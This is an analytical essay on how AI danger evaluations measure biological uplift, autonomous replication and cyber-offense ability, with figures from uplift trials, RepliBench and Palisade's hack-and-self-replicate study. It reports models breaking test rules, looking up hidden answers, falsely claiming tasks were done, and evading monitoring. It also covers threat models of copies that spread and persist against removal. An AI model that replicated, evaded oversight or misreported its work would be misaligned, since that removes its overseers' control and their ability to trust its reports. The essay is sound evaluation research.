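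Anthropic had a stranger version of this problem with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, after testing whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes what appears to be the same trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

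In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) noticed that Anthropic's threshold for "significant additional risk" was five times the score of the group with only internet access. That group scored 25%, so a group with the model would have had to score 125%. This would make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic hadn't published the scale. Anthropic also gave the threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Ho and Berg's best guess was that this meant the gain divided by the score with the model. By that definition, the score without the model is a fifth of the score with it at the threshold, which again gives 125%.

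If scores do stop at 100%, the largest possible ratio is 1 divided by the internet-only score, so the better people do without AI, the harder it is for any model to count as dangerous. If the internet-only group scores 25%, a model can raise that score at most fourfold. Once the group scores above 20%, no model can reach a fivefold threshold, even if the people using it get everything right.

Odds have no such ceiling. A 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3, and multiplying those odds by five gives 5 to 3, or a 62.5% chance. The 4.16 in the in silico study appears to be a ratio of odds. Zhang and colleagues label its interval that way, and multiplying the odds at 5% accuracy by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. The novices' percentage accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. The laboratory trial's 1.25 for cell culture is a ratio of percentages, and would be about 1.8 as a ratio of odds. The two studies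 still disagree, but by less than comparing 4.16 with 1.25 suggests.

The difference in success rates is usually more useful than the ratio for estimating harm, because it can be multiplied by the number of people who try. If 1,000 people attempt something and a model doubles their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, one more person succeeds. If it doubles their chance from 10% to 20%, a hundred more do. A ratio can be applied to people with a different starting point only if it stays the same for them, and it often can't, if only because success rates can't exceed 100%. A prediction about uplift should therefore state whether it is about the difference or the ratio, and give the expected score of the internet-only group.

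### Unpractised hands or bad advice?

People have explained the wet-lab result in two ways. The reassuring explanation is *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people find hard to write down or teach. If success depends on skills learned through practice, a chatbot could answer any virology question correctly and still not be much use to a beginner. Some of Hong and colleagues' observations fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

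The less reassuring explanation is that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough yet. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) argue for this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, citing a reanalysis of the cloning task by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute. The task starts with a choice of materials and method that people can make entirely at a computer, which is where models should have been most likely to help.

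The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people with models as requesting the correct materials. The reanalysis found that many of them had requested several options, including the correct ones, and had then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted according to what people used in their final attempt:

- 17 never requested any materials.
- 27 used the wrong materials.
- 4 used the right materials with the wrong method.
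- 29 used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of these succeeded.

So the success rate of the hands-on work may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), although the original count implied about 21% (12 of 56). More people made mistakes in choosing what to do (31) than chose well and then failed (17).

The 41% may be too high, because people who chose well may also have been more careful workers, but it gives a rough upper estimate of how much the bad choices lowered the success rate. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have finished, or 32%. In the internet-only group, 14 of 76 finished, or 18%. On this estimate, better advice could have turned a slight disadvantage into a substantial gain, at least in this one task.

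Wrong advice therefore explains part of the null result, but it is hard to say how much. The new counts cover only people with models, so we can't tell from them whether the internet-only group made the same mistakes as often. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, which suggests that the models failed to help people rather than making them do worse. Hands-on work also mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan didn't succeed.

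The results across tasks also count against the simplest version of the tacit-knowledge explanation. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard for novices because it usually requires training from a mentor. But more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at it, and models added more successes there than on any other task. Models added none in cloning, where many people went wrong before any manual skill was involved. If hands-on skill had been the only barrier, we would expect roughly the opposite.

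Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, say that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without, while learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that expert judgement of this kind is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest kinds of misuse wouldn't require it. As evidence that ordinary laboratory skills are within reach, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the school pupils who compete internationally to engineer organisms.

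Most of those students had teachers, though, while the trial's participants had a laboratory but no teacher. After eight weeks, fewer than one in five in either group had completed the cloning task. The question for Jia and colleagues is how many of them failed for lack of skill, and the reanalysis suggests fewer than people first thought. SecureBio published both this essay and the reanalysis, and its researchers also took part in the in silico study, so much of the evidence against the tacit-knowledge barrier comes from one organisation.

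The obvious way to decide between the explanations is to repeat the trial with newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better than the older models did. Under either explanation, a new trial should show more people choosing well. More people should also finish if bad advice was the main problem, but about as many as before if the main problem was hands-on skill. The result could still be disputed. Before the original trial began, Ho and Berg warned that wet-lab studies could overestimate uplift by providing a ready-made laboratory, and underestimate it by ending too soon or using people less motivated than a real attacker.

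### The Virology Capabilities Test

Companies can't run an eight-week trial for every model, so they rely heavily on written tests. Ho and Berg looked for biology evaluations that eight AI companies had published by June 2025. Tests with automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The reviewers found no biology results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Results for one company's model on another company's private test were also rare.

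The reviewers considered the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) the most informative of the three most common tests. They compared most of the second test to science quiz questions. In part of the third, models must find errors inserted into published procedures, although a real user could look up the correct version.

SecureBio designed the VCT to measure how well a model can diagnose problems in virology experiments. Many questions include images, and the authors tried to write questions that reflect practical experience and that nobody could answer by searching the internet. In the usual format, the model gets a list of statements and has to pick all the correct ones and no others. With five statements there are 32 combinations, so random guessing succeeds about 3% of the time.

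This makes low percentages more impressive than they look. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Novices in the in silico study scored 5.1% with the internet alone, not much better than guessing, and 27.7% with models. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% by itself in 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% in 2026.

Whether the VCT is "saturated" depends on what the word means. Anthropic called it saturated in 2025 because its model had outscored the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake, because the best score at the time was far below 100%. They disagree partly about what the test is for. The VCT is no longer useful for detecting when leading models match experts, but it can still be used to compare those models with each other.

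Now that leading models have outscored the experts, it is no longer plausible that they lack the written knowledge to diagnose many specialised virology problems, including some that depend on experience. Anyone who thought a lack of such knowledge was the main thing stopping a beginner has more reason to worry than before.

But it doesn't show that a beginner can get that knowledge out of the model. The novices in the in silico study could use o3 and other models, yet they scored well below o3 alone, although they answered only a selection of the questions. They were also overconfident. Across the study, when novices with models said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average. Someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may waste weeks on the bad one. Hong and colleagues add that experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice whose experiment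 has failed may not know what to ask.

Ho and Berg concluded that a poor score on published tests is reassuring, but a good score is very hard to interpret. Anthropic later concluded the same about its own tests. Ho and Berg didn't think the published tests gave strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could no longer rule out that possibility.

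### Uplift for experts

Other trials start with experts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with the model, describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a difficult virus. They did not carry out the procedure. Six people had only the internet, ten had the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. In five more runs, Mythos Preview worked without a human participant.

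Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Plans from the Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures and those from the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview plans were significantly better than those of the internet-only group. The five runs without a human averaged 4.0, so here too people added little to what the model could do alone.

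Yet no participant wrote a complete procedure, and even the best plan had two critical failures. Mythos Preview gave biologists substantial uplift if the outcome is the quality of the plan, but none if the outcome is a plan that would work, because nobody produced one with or without it. The Active Site trial found the same difference between progress and completion, though its participants and their work were very different. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable, so the result was well short of alarming by its own standard.

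Anthropic also uses "uplift" for experts' ratings of a model's help, rather than a comparison between groups. More than a dozen experts questioned Mythos Preview and rated its uplift on a scale from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2, which means that the model saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. These ratings record how good the advice seemed, and nobody measured how the same experts would have performed without it. Such impressions call for caution, because the Active Site participants' opinions of their models changed, and the programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

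Novice uplift and expert uplift are different targets because the two groups need different help. A novice needs the basics, while an expert needs help with a few specific obstacles and can ask precise questions and discard bad answers. Some of Anthropic's experts thought that the model "helps most where the user knows least", but one cautioned that people may just be worse at noticing errors outside their own field. In a further trial with ten biologists, graders found that the model sometimes developed an unworkable idea without questioning it. An expert has a fair chance of catching such a mistake, but a novice may miss it.

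A null result with undergraduates is therefore weak evidence about a trained team. If experts learn to use a new model well before beginners do, novice trials will detect a growing danger late. But there are far more novices than experts, so a small gain for novices could matter more in total. Which group deserves more attention depends on how many people in each would want to cause harm, which no uplift trial measures.

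Companies' thresholds reflect the distinction, but not always clearly. At the time of the Mythos Preview card, a model met Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" expert-backed teams. Anthropic admitted that, read very literally, this already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such teams generally more productive. It had meant much greater help, like constant access to a world-leading expert. Anthropic said it would probably revise the wording, and it did so in May.

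The expert results have become harder to interpret as models improve. In the card for the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes that the model doesn't reach the threshold for novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thinks that without safeguards the model can significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. An outside analysis, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (CB stands for chemical and biological), agrees that the next version probably doesn't reach the threshold either. Its main concern is that the conclusion depends on subjective grading by a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. It also says that one automated test may have given the human participants between 2 and 10 times the resources it gave the model, which could have made the model look weaker than it is.

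OpenAI has started to test models without a human user. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes its description of an evaluation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms and recover from mistakes. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for "concerning uplift" on this test. It isn't obvious what uplift would mean there, because if a model can do all the work in a well-equipped automated laboratory, the user's skill hardly matters. The important comparison is then between people with access to such a laboratory and people without it.

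A forecaster would most like to know whether these measures rank models in the same order. The two February studies can't show this, because participants could switch freely between several models. The Anthropic card allows a small comparison between two models. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 on the VCT (57.4% against 48.3%), in the protocol trial, and, narrowly, on two long virology tasks. But graders saw no clear improvement over earlier models in the trial with ten biologists, and Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on a test related to suppliers' screening of orders. Most of the measures therefore agree about this pair, but one pair of models from the same company is very little evidence that they would agree about others.

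The protocol trial also included results for a third model, the older Claude Opus 4.5. People who used it averaged 5.6 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people who used Opus 4.6. With ten people in each group, the difference could be chance. Anthropic also points out that the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the Opus 4.6 group had only three.

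## What counts as autonomous replication, and do its parts add up?

Autonomous replication looks easier to define than biological uplift. Testing for it requires no volunteers or comparison group, and either a new copy of the model is running or it isn't. But the clairvoyant would still need to know whether the copy has to include the model's *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training and can't run without, or only the program that connects the model to its tools. The definition would also have to specify who provides the computer and how long the copy has to keep running.

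*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) grades replication and persistence on separate scales from 0 to 5. On the replication scale, level 0 is copying a file within a folder, level 1 is starting a new process on the same computer, level 3 is copying to a remote machine, and level 4 is spreading across a network. On the persistence scale, a copy at level 0 stops when the original does, a copy at level 2 restarts on a schedule, and a copy at level 5 sits in the hardware. Two people could agree on a model's level on both scales and still disagree about whether it can replicate, because they may require different levels.

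The researchers tested eight models on five tasks from the lower half of these scales, and the models succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts. The practice computers had about one gigabyte of disk space, far too little to hold a leading model's weights, so the agents could only have copied their own program. The tasks also did not include earning money or getting computing power.

Even on these small tasks, how models rank depends on what you count. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all five tasks but came last on the overall score, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed two and tied for first. The overall score also counts speed, stealth and low resource use, and its averaging method sharply lowers the score of a model that does very badly on one or two tasks.

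OpenAI's definition of "autonomous replication and adaptation" is far more demanding. The model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and expand its operations, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. A model that could copy itself to thousands of computers but do little damage there would not qualify. The model must also do all this without using abilities that OpenAI tracks in other categories, such as cybersecurity. This rule avoids counting the same danger twice, but read literally, it excludes a model that spreads by breaking into computers, one of the most obvious ways to spread.

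### The "self-replicating red line"

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems had "surpassed the self-replicating red line". They connected each of two models with public weights to a program that could run commands, and told it to replicate itself on a device it could already use. A trial succeeded if the model, without human help, produced a separate working copy with the same functions while the original kept running. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in 5 of 10. In one of the failures, the model shut itself down by mistake.

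Earlier that year, OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o, a stronger model in most respects, succeeded in none of 100 trials on autonomous replication and adaptation tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used that term for a model's ability to copy itself and also earn money to buy more computing power.

Both results can be right, though the headlines appear to conflict. Pan's models already had their weights and a computer, with no bills to pay and nobody trying to stop them. The job took roughly 30 steps of the kind that system administrators do every day. A model could manage that and still be unable to pay for a second day of computing. Definitions may not explain the whole difference, because the two teams also tested different models with different supporting software.

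### RepliBench

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried to cover the broader definition in 2025. AISI's *RepliBench* starts from *fault tree analysis*, a method engineers use to work backwards from an event to everything that has to happen first. The researchers arrived at four domains:

- obtaining the model's weights from wherever its developer keeps them;
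- replicating onto new computers;
- obtaining resources, meaning money or computing power;
- persisting there, which includes avoiding human attempts to regain control.

They divided these into 86 tasks in 20 families and ran them in a closed environment, simulating outside services where possible.

*RepliBench* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when tested on only the hardest variants. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that usually fails can still score well. If the attempts are independent, a 7% success rate per attempt gives a score just over 50%.

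Models did well at tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting computers and moving cryptocurrency. They did badly at passing identity checks, getting weights past realistic defences, and setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

AISI argues that if a model can't do all these tasks, it probably can't replicate autonomously. It does not claim that a model that can do them all could combine them to replicate.

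The argument from failure holds only if the tree includes every route. A model that can't pass an identity check can't rent a computer from a company that requires one, but it might break into a computer instead, or a person might open the account for it. AISI acknowledges this by limiting its argument to the "model we are considering", meaning its own account of how replication would happen. Models can also fail for reasons other than inability. Some stopped early, said they had finished tasks they hadn't started, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue.

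*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) compares RepliBench with the work of Pan's team. The October review covers models up to mid-2025 and rates studies on whether they measure what they intend to, whether they cover all of it, and whether their results carry over to real conditions. The reviewers considered Pan's work weak evidence that models could replicate and RepliBench weak evidence that they couldn't, so they rated the overall evidence "speculative".

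Pan's team tested a complete process under very easy conditions, while AISI tested many harder parts separately. A model could easily pass the first test and fail the second, so the results don't conflict. Calling the combined evidence speculative would be reasonable if the two studies measured the same ability, but because they didn't, it leaves out what each study established.

### The arithmetic of a chain

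Suppose that replication takes four stages, one from each of AISI's domains, and that success at one stage makes success at the others neither more nor less likely. The chance of completing all four is then:

chance of the whole = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

If a model succeeds at each stage 90% of the time, it completes the chain 66% of the time. At 50% per stage, that falls to 6%. To complete the chain 90% of the time, the model would need a success rate of about 97% at every stage.

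This matters for forecasting because the success rate for the complete chain can change much faster than the rate for each stage. Raising the rate at each stage from 50% to 90% less than doubles it, but makes completing the chain ten times as likely. Someone who tracked only complete successes would see almost nothing for a while, then a sudden jump.

The formula fails if stages share causes of success or failure. For example, a model might understand its situation half the time and succeed at every stage, and misunderstand it the other half and fail at every stage. Each stage then has a 50% success rate, and so does the whole chain. A chain can't succeed more often than its weakest stage, and it succeeds least often when the stages' failures overlap as little as possible. Four stages that each fail 10% of the time can spoil at most 40% of runs, so the chain succeeds between 60% and 90% of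 the time. For four stages that each succeed 50% of the time, the range is 0% to 50%, so the separate scores provide very little information about the whole chain.

Retries also raise the chance of success. With three independent attempts at each stage, a 50% chance of passing a stage becomes 87.5%, and the chance of completing all four stages rises from 6% to 59%. But a model may repeat the same mistake each time, and outside a test, a failed attempt may alert somebody.

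An agent can also fail in moving from one stage to the next. When testers examine a stage separately, they start the agent with the earlier work already done correctly. In a real attempt, each stage starts with whatever the previous one left behind. Agents can also handle only a limited amount of text at once, so a long struggle with an early stage may leave too little room for later work.

Multiplying the stages' success rates gives the correct overall rate if each one is measured among runs that completed all the earlier stages. But measuring those rates requires running the whole chain.

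### Replication across machines

In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, did this in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told agents to break into a practice server, copy a model and the software it needed onto the server, and get the copy running. No human helped after the initial instruction. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

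The table shows how far five models got on the first practice server. It leaves out runs in which the model refused, and each column covers 36 to 48 runs.

| Share of runs that reached each stage | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full control of the server** | 100% | 100% | 97% | 58% | 64% |
| **Weights copied** | 22% | 86% | 97% | 56% | 19% |
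| **Model started** | 11% | 70% | 94% | 33% | 19% |
| **Copy answers requests** | 6% | 16% | 81% | 33% | 19% |

A test of the break-in alone would have been a poor guide to how often each model produced a working copy. Claude Opus 4 took control of the server in every run but produced a working copy in only 6%. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model, took control in 58% of runs and produced a working copy in 33%. The setup may explain part of this difference, because the Claude models did everything with one agent, while the Qwen models passed the copying to a second agent.

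Qwen3.5-122B had its lowest success rate at that handover. It gained control of the server in 30 of 47 runs, but started the second agent in only 15 of them. Of those 15 agents, 12 found the model's files, 9 copied the weights, and all 9 got a working copy running. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded at 27 of 28 handovers. A benchmark that tested breaking in and copying separately would not have measured the handover.

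Each stage's rate counts only runs that completed the previous stage, so the rates must multiply to the final 19%. Their match with the final rate is therefore not evidence that separately measured parts would have predicted the whole. Applying one model's rate to another is a slightly better test. Once Opus 4 had started the copied model, the copy answered requests half the time. Opus 4.5 started the copied model in 70% of its runs, so Opus 4's rate predicts a working copy in 35%. The actual figure was 16%. Only four Opus 4 runs got far enough to count, so the difference may be chance. Those four may also have gone unusually smoothly, which is a common problem with rates for late stages.

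The stages don't always form a single chain, either. A second practice server allowed a route that skipped a stage, so 107 runs gained full control although only 90 had completed the stage listed before it. That gives the step a success rate of 119%.

The speed of improvement fits the chain arithmetic well. For Anthropic's models, complete successes rose from 6% with Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 16% with Opus 4.5 in November and 81% with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Most of the last jump came from one stage. Among runs that had started the copied model, the share that ended with a working copy rose from 23% to 85%. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 33% with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Either result would have been hard to predict from the earlier totals, but the stage-by-stage results for Opus 4.5 at least showed where one improvement would make a large difference.

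Air and colleagues also cite AISI's measurements of replication ability, which rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. On Palisade's complete chain, the four Claude and GPT models from 2025 scored between 0% and 16%. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four 13% of the time. The tests are too different for the match to mean much, but we should expect a gap of this size between success on the parts and success on the whole.

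### What the experiment left out

The Claude and GPT models had to copy Qwen3.5-122B instead of themselves, because their own weights are on their developers' computers. Opus 4.6's 81% is therefore its success rate at installing another company's model. To replicate itself, it would first have to get its own weights past Anthropic's security. The Qwen models did copy their own weights, but those are public, so exfiltrating weights, one of AISI's four domains, hardly applies to them.

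If we count refusals as failures, Opus 4.6's success rate falls from 81% to 72%, GPT-5.4's from 33% to 15%, and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19% to 7%. Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring ability, but forecasters have to specify which rate they are predicting.

The practice servers each had one easy weakness and none of the defences of a well-run company. The agents also knew which server to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find a server that it could reach and break into, with enough computing power to run the copy. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle to replication in the real world, but they didn't test it. They also didn't test whether a copy could earn money or survive attempts to remove it.

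The paper also tests whether copies can make further copies. Saved versions of successful Qwen3.5-122B copies succeeded in 9% of attempts against a second server and 6% against a third group of servers. At those rates, a run that started from the beginning would get through all three stages about once in a thousand attempts. Yet in a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. If its 33% success rate on the first practice server had applied at each step, the chance of this would have been about 4%. The paper describes only one chain and gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that a chain is possible but not how often one would work.

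Low success rates would not necessarily prevent a model from spreading. The number of copies grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it:

new copies per copy = attempts before removal × chance of success per attempt

At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts to replace itself. Each replication in the experiment took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. Time alone might therefore not limit replication much, but the supply of suitable servers could. The experiment measured the chance of success under easy conditions, but not how many attempts a copy could make. Predicting whether a model would spread requires both numbers, which defenders could reduce.

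### Can scores on the parts predict the whole?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a similar multiplication on a broader target in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. In November, they published separate scores for 13 models on misaligned motives, ability to cause harm, and evasion of monitoring, based on 29 evaluation tasks. They multiplied each model's three scores and compared the product with how often the model pursued a harmful goal undetected in 400 simulated cases.

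Across models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Together, the parts predicted quite well which models were riskier, but much less well what a particular model would do in a particular situation.

This gives some support to ranking models by testing parts, though none of it is about replication itself. It doesn't show that the product is the right probability, because a correlation stays the same if every prediction is twice as high as it should be. The researchers also built each scenario by combining one item from each of the three groups, so the simulations had much the same structure as the score, but a real incident might not.

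### Replication in company frameworks

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities in general. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation of the stricter safeguards, but would not automatically require them. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, "would not necessitate" the stricter safeguards.

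That is a judgment about how dangerous replication is, and it doesn't depend on whether models can replicate. A higher success rate on Palisade's servers wouldn't refute it, but evidence that copies could survive and spread among defended computers might.

The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy has no entry for replication. The closest of its four thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A model could reach this threshold without leaving Anthropic's computers, and one that copied itself between poorly protected servers might not. The changelog doesn't explain why replication is missing, and the revisions through July 2026 don't mention bringing it back.

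OpenAI used to include replication in a tracked category called "model autonomy". In April 2025, it split up that category, keeping self-improvement as a tracked category with thresholds and moving replication to a research category, which has none. OpenAI said the threat models for how replication could lead to harm were "not yet sufficiently mature".

OpenAI makes a risk a tracked category only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It doesn't say which of these criteria replication fails. Measurability is an obvious candidate, because the results depend so much on the definition. Novelty could be another, because ordinary malicious software has copied itself between computers for decades.

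OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, partly brings back replication. It illustrates its highest tier of loss of control with a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity "against active countermeasures". Palisade's agents faced no countermeasures, so their success rates are weak evidence of whether a model has reached that tier. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and expects that they may change substantially.

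After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI concentrated on containing and monitoring them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for risky workloads but does not mention replication. This emphasis makes sense because a model can do serious damage outside its test environment without copying itself. The argument for measuring replication separately is that it determines whether defenders can stop the damage in one place. Air and colleagues point out that if a model has spread, defenders have to disable every copy.

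## Which ability does "cyber offense" name?

Under the definition, any of three abilities counts as cyber offense: finding weaknesses, building attacks from them, or running a whole intrusion. Developers also worry about a fourth, helping a human attacker with any of these. A model could be good at one and poor at the others, as people are. Many people who break into networks for a living, for example, have never found a new flaw.

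Testers have built different kinds of test for these abilities:

| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capture-the-flag challenge** | A small practice system with a known solution | Finding a hidden piece of text | Choosing a target, judging what is worth pursuing, avoiding detection |
| **Exploit-building suite** | A flaw that somebody else has found | A working attack on the program | Finding the flaw, and everything that comes after the attack |
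| **Test on real software** | A current product and a security goal | Reaching the goal | The organisation that uses the product, and the people defending it |
| **Simulated company network** | A network, and often a way into it | Reaching a final goal deep inside | Usually a security team and real users |
| **Human uplift trial** | A person to work with | People achieve more with the model than without it | Attackers with other skills, more time or newer models |

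### Capture-the-flag challenges and task length

The best models can now solve most capture-the-flag challenges. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in solve rates from 6% to over 75% within twenty months. It also cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93% of Cybench, a widely used set of these challenges, on the first try.

AISI converts models' scores on its own set of narrow challenges into a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the challenges and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

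AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. At those rates, the horizon would grow about threefold or about sixfold in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the test used to measure it. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), because without the limit models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. Only six of the challenges would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can tell that the model's horizon is long but not how long. A long horizon doesn't necessarily mean the model could replace an expert for that many hours, since models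 still struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

Models sometimes solve a challenge in a way the testers didn't intend. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes AISI tests in which all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes took shortcuts or broke explicit rules. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which agents got a challenge's hidden text from blog posts. Some of this behaviour is a useful skill, because a real attacker has no rules to follow, but looking up the answer doesn't show whether an agent can break into a system.

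Scores can also be too low. Graders may count a refusal as a failure, or a small token budget may cut off an attempt that was going well. Kirgis and colleagues recommend reading the record of what each agent did, because a pass-or-fail score doesn't show why an agent failed.

### Finding a flaw and building an attack

An *exploit* is a working attack that uses a flaw in a program. In each of the ExploitGym suite's 898 cases, the model gets an input that triggers a flaw and has to develop it into an exploit. The cases come from ordinary programs, a browser component and the core of the Linux operating system. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reports that the two best models were Mythos Preview, which solved 157 cases (17%), and GPT-5.5, which solved 120 (13%). The same two models had solved almost all of AISI's narrow challenges.

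Another suite, ExploitBench, also starts from a known flaw, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. Astra is newer than the other two models, so the jump from 17% to 100% reflects both real progress and differences between the suites. Siddik warns that such benchmarks vary in their tasks and criteria for success. Predictions of when models will master exploit-building therefore need to specify the suite.

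Finding a flaw can be much harder than exploiting it. Siddik cites an early experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of serious, publicly known flaws when given a description of each, but only 7% without the descriptions.

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, describes a similar gap between planted and real flaws. Testers gave models a small program in which they had planted a flaw and a large, widely used piece of code with a real one. The report says models of every kind did almost perfectly on the planted flaw, but this is hard to reconcile with its own ranking, in which eight of 18 models scored zero for vulnerability research. Only Anthropic's leading models identified the real flaw, and only one of them, Claude Mythos 5, understood it well enough to exploit it. Another company's model examined the right part of the code and decided that it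 was safe. The test included only one real flaw, so it can't show how often models find them.

Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive skills, has a much larger sample. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Some require the model to find a new flaw, and others to exploit a known one in a realistic setting. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database.

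Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol solved 14% of the easy ones and 17% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" group. The predictions were right about which challenges were out of reach, but were a poor guide to the order in which models would solve the rest.

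### Company networks, with and without defenders

A *cyber range* is a simulated network of many machines that a model has to work through by itself. AISI says its early ranges gave the model network access from the start, contained a chain of weaknesses the designers had planted, and had no defenders. One, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. In tests AISI reported in May 2026, Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Both models had near-perfect scores on the longest of AISI's narrow challenges, so doing well on those did not guarantee that a model would finish a range.

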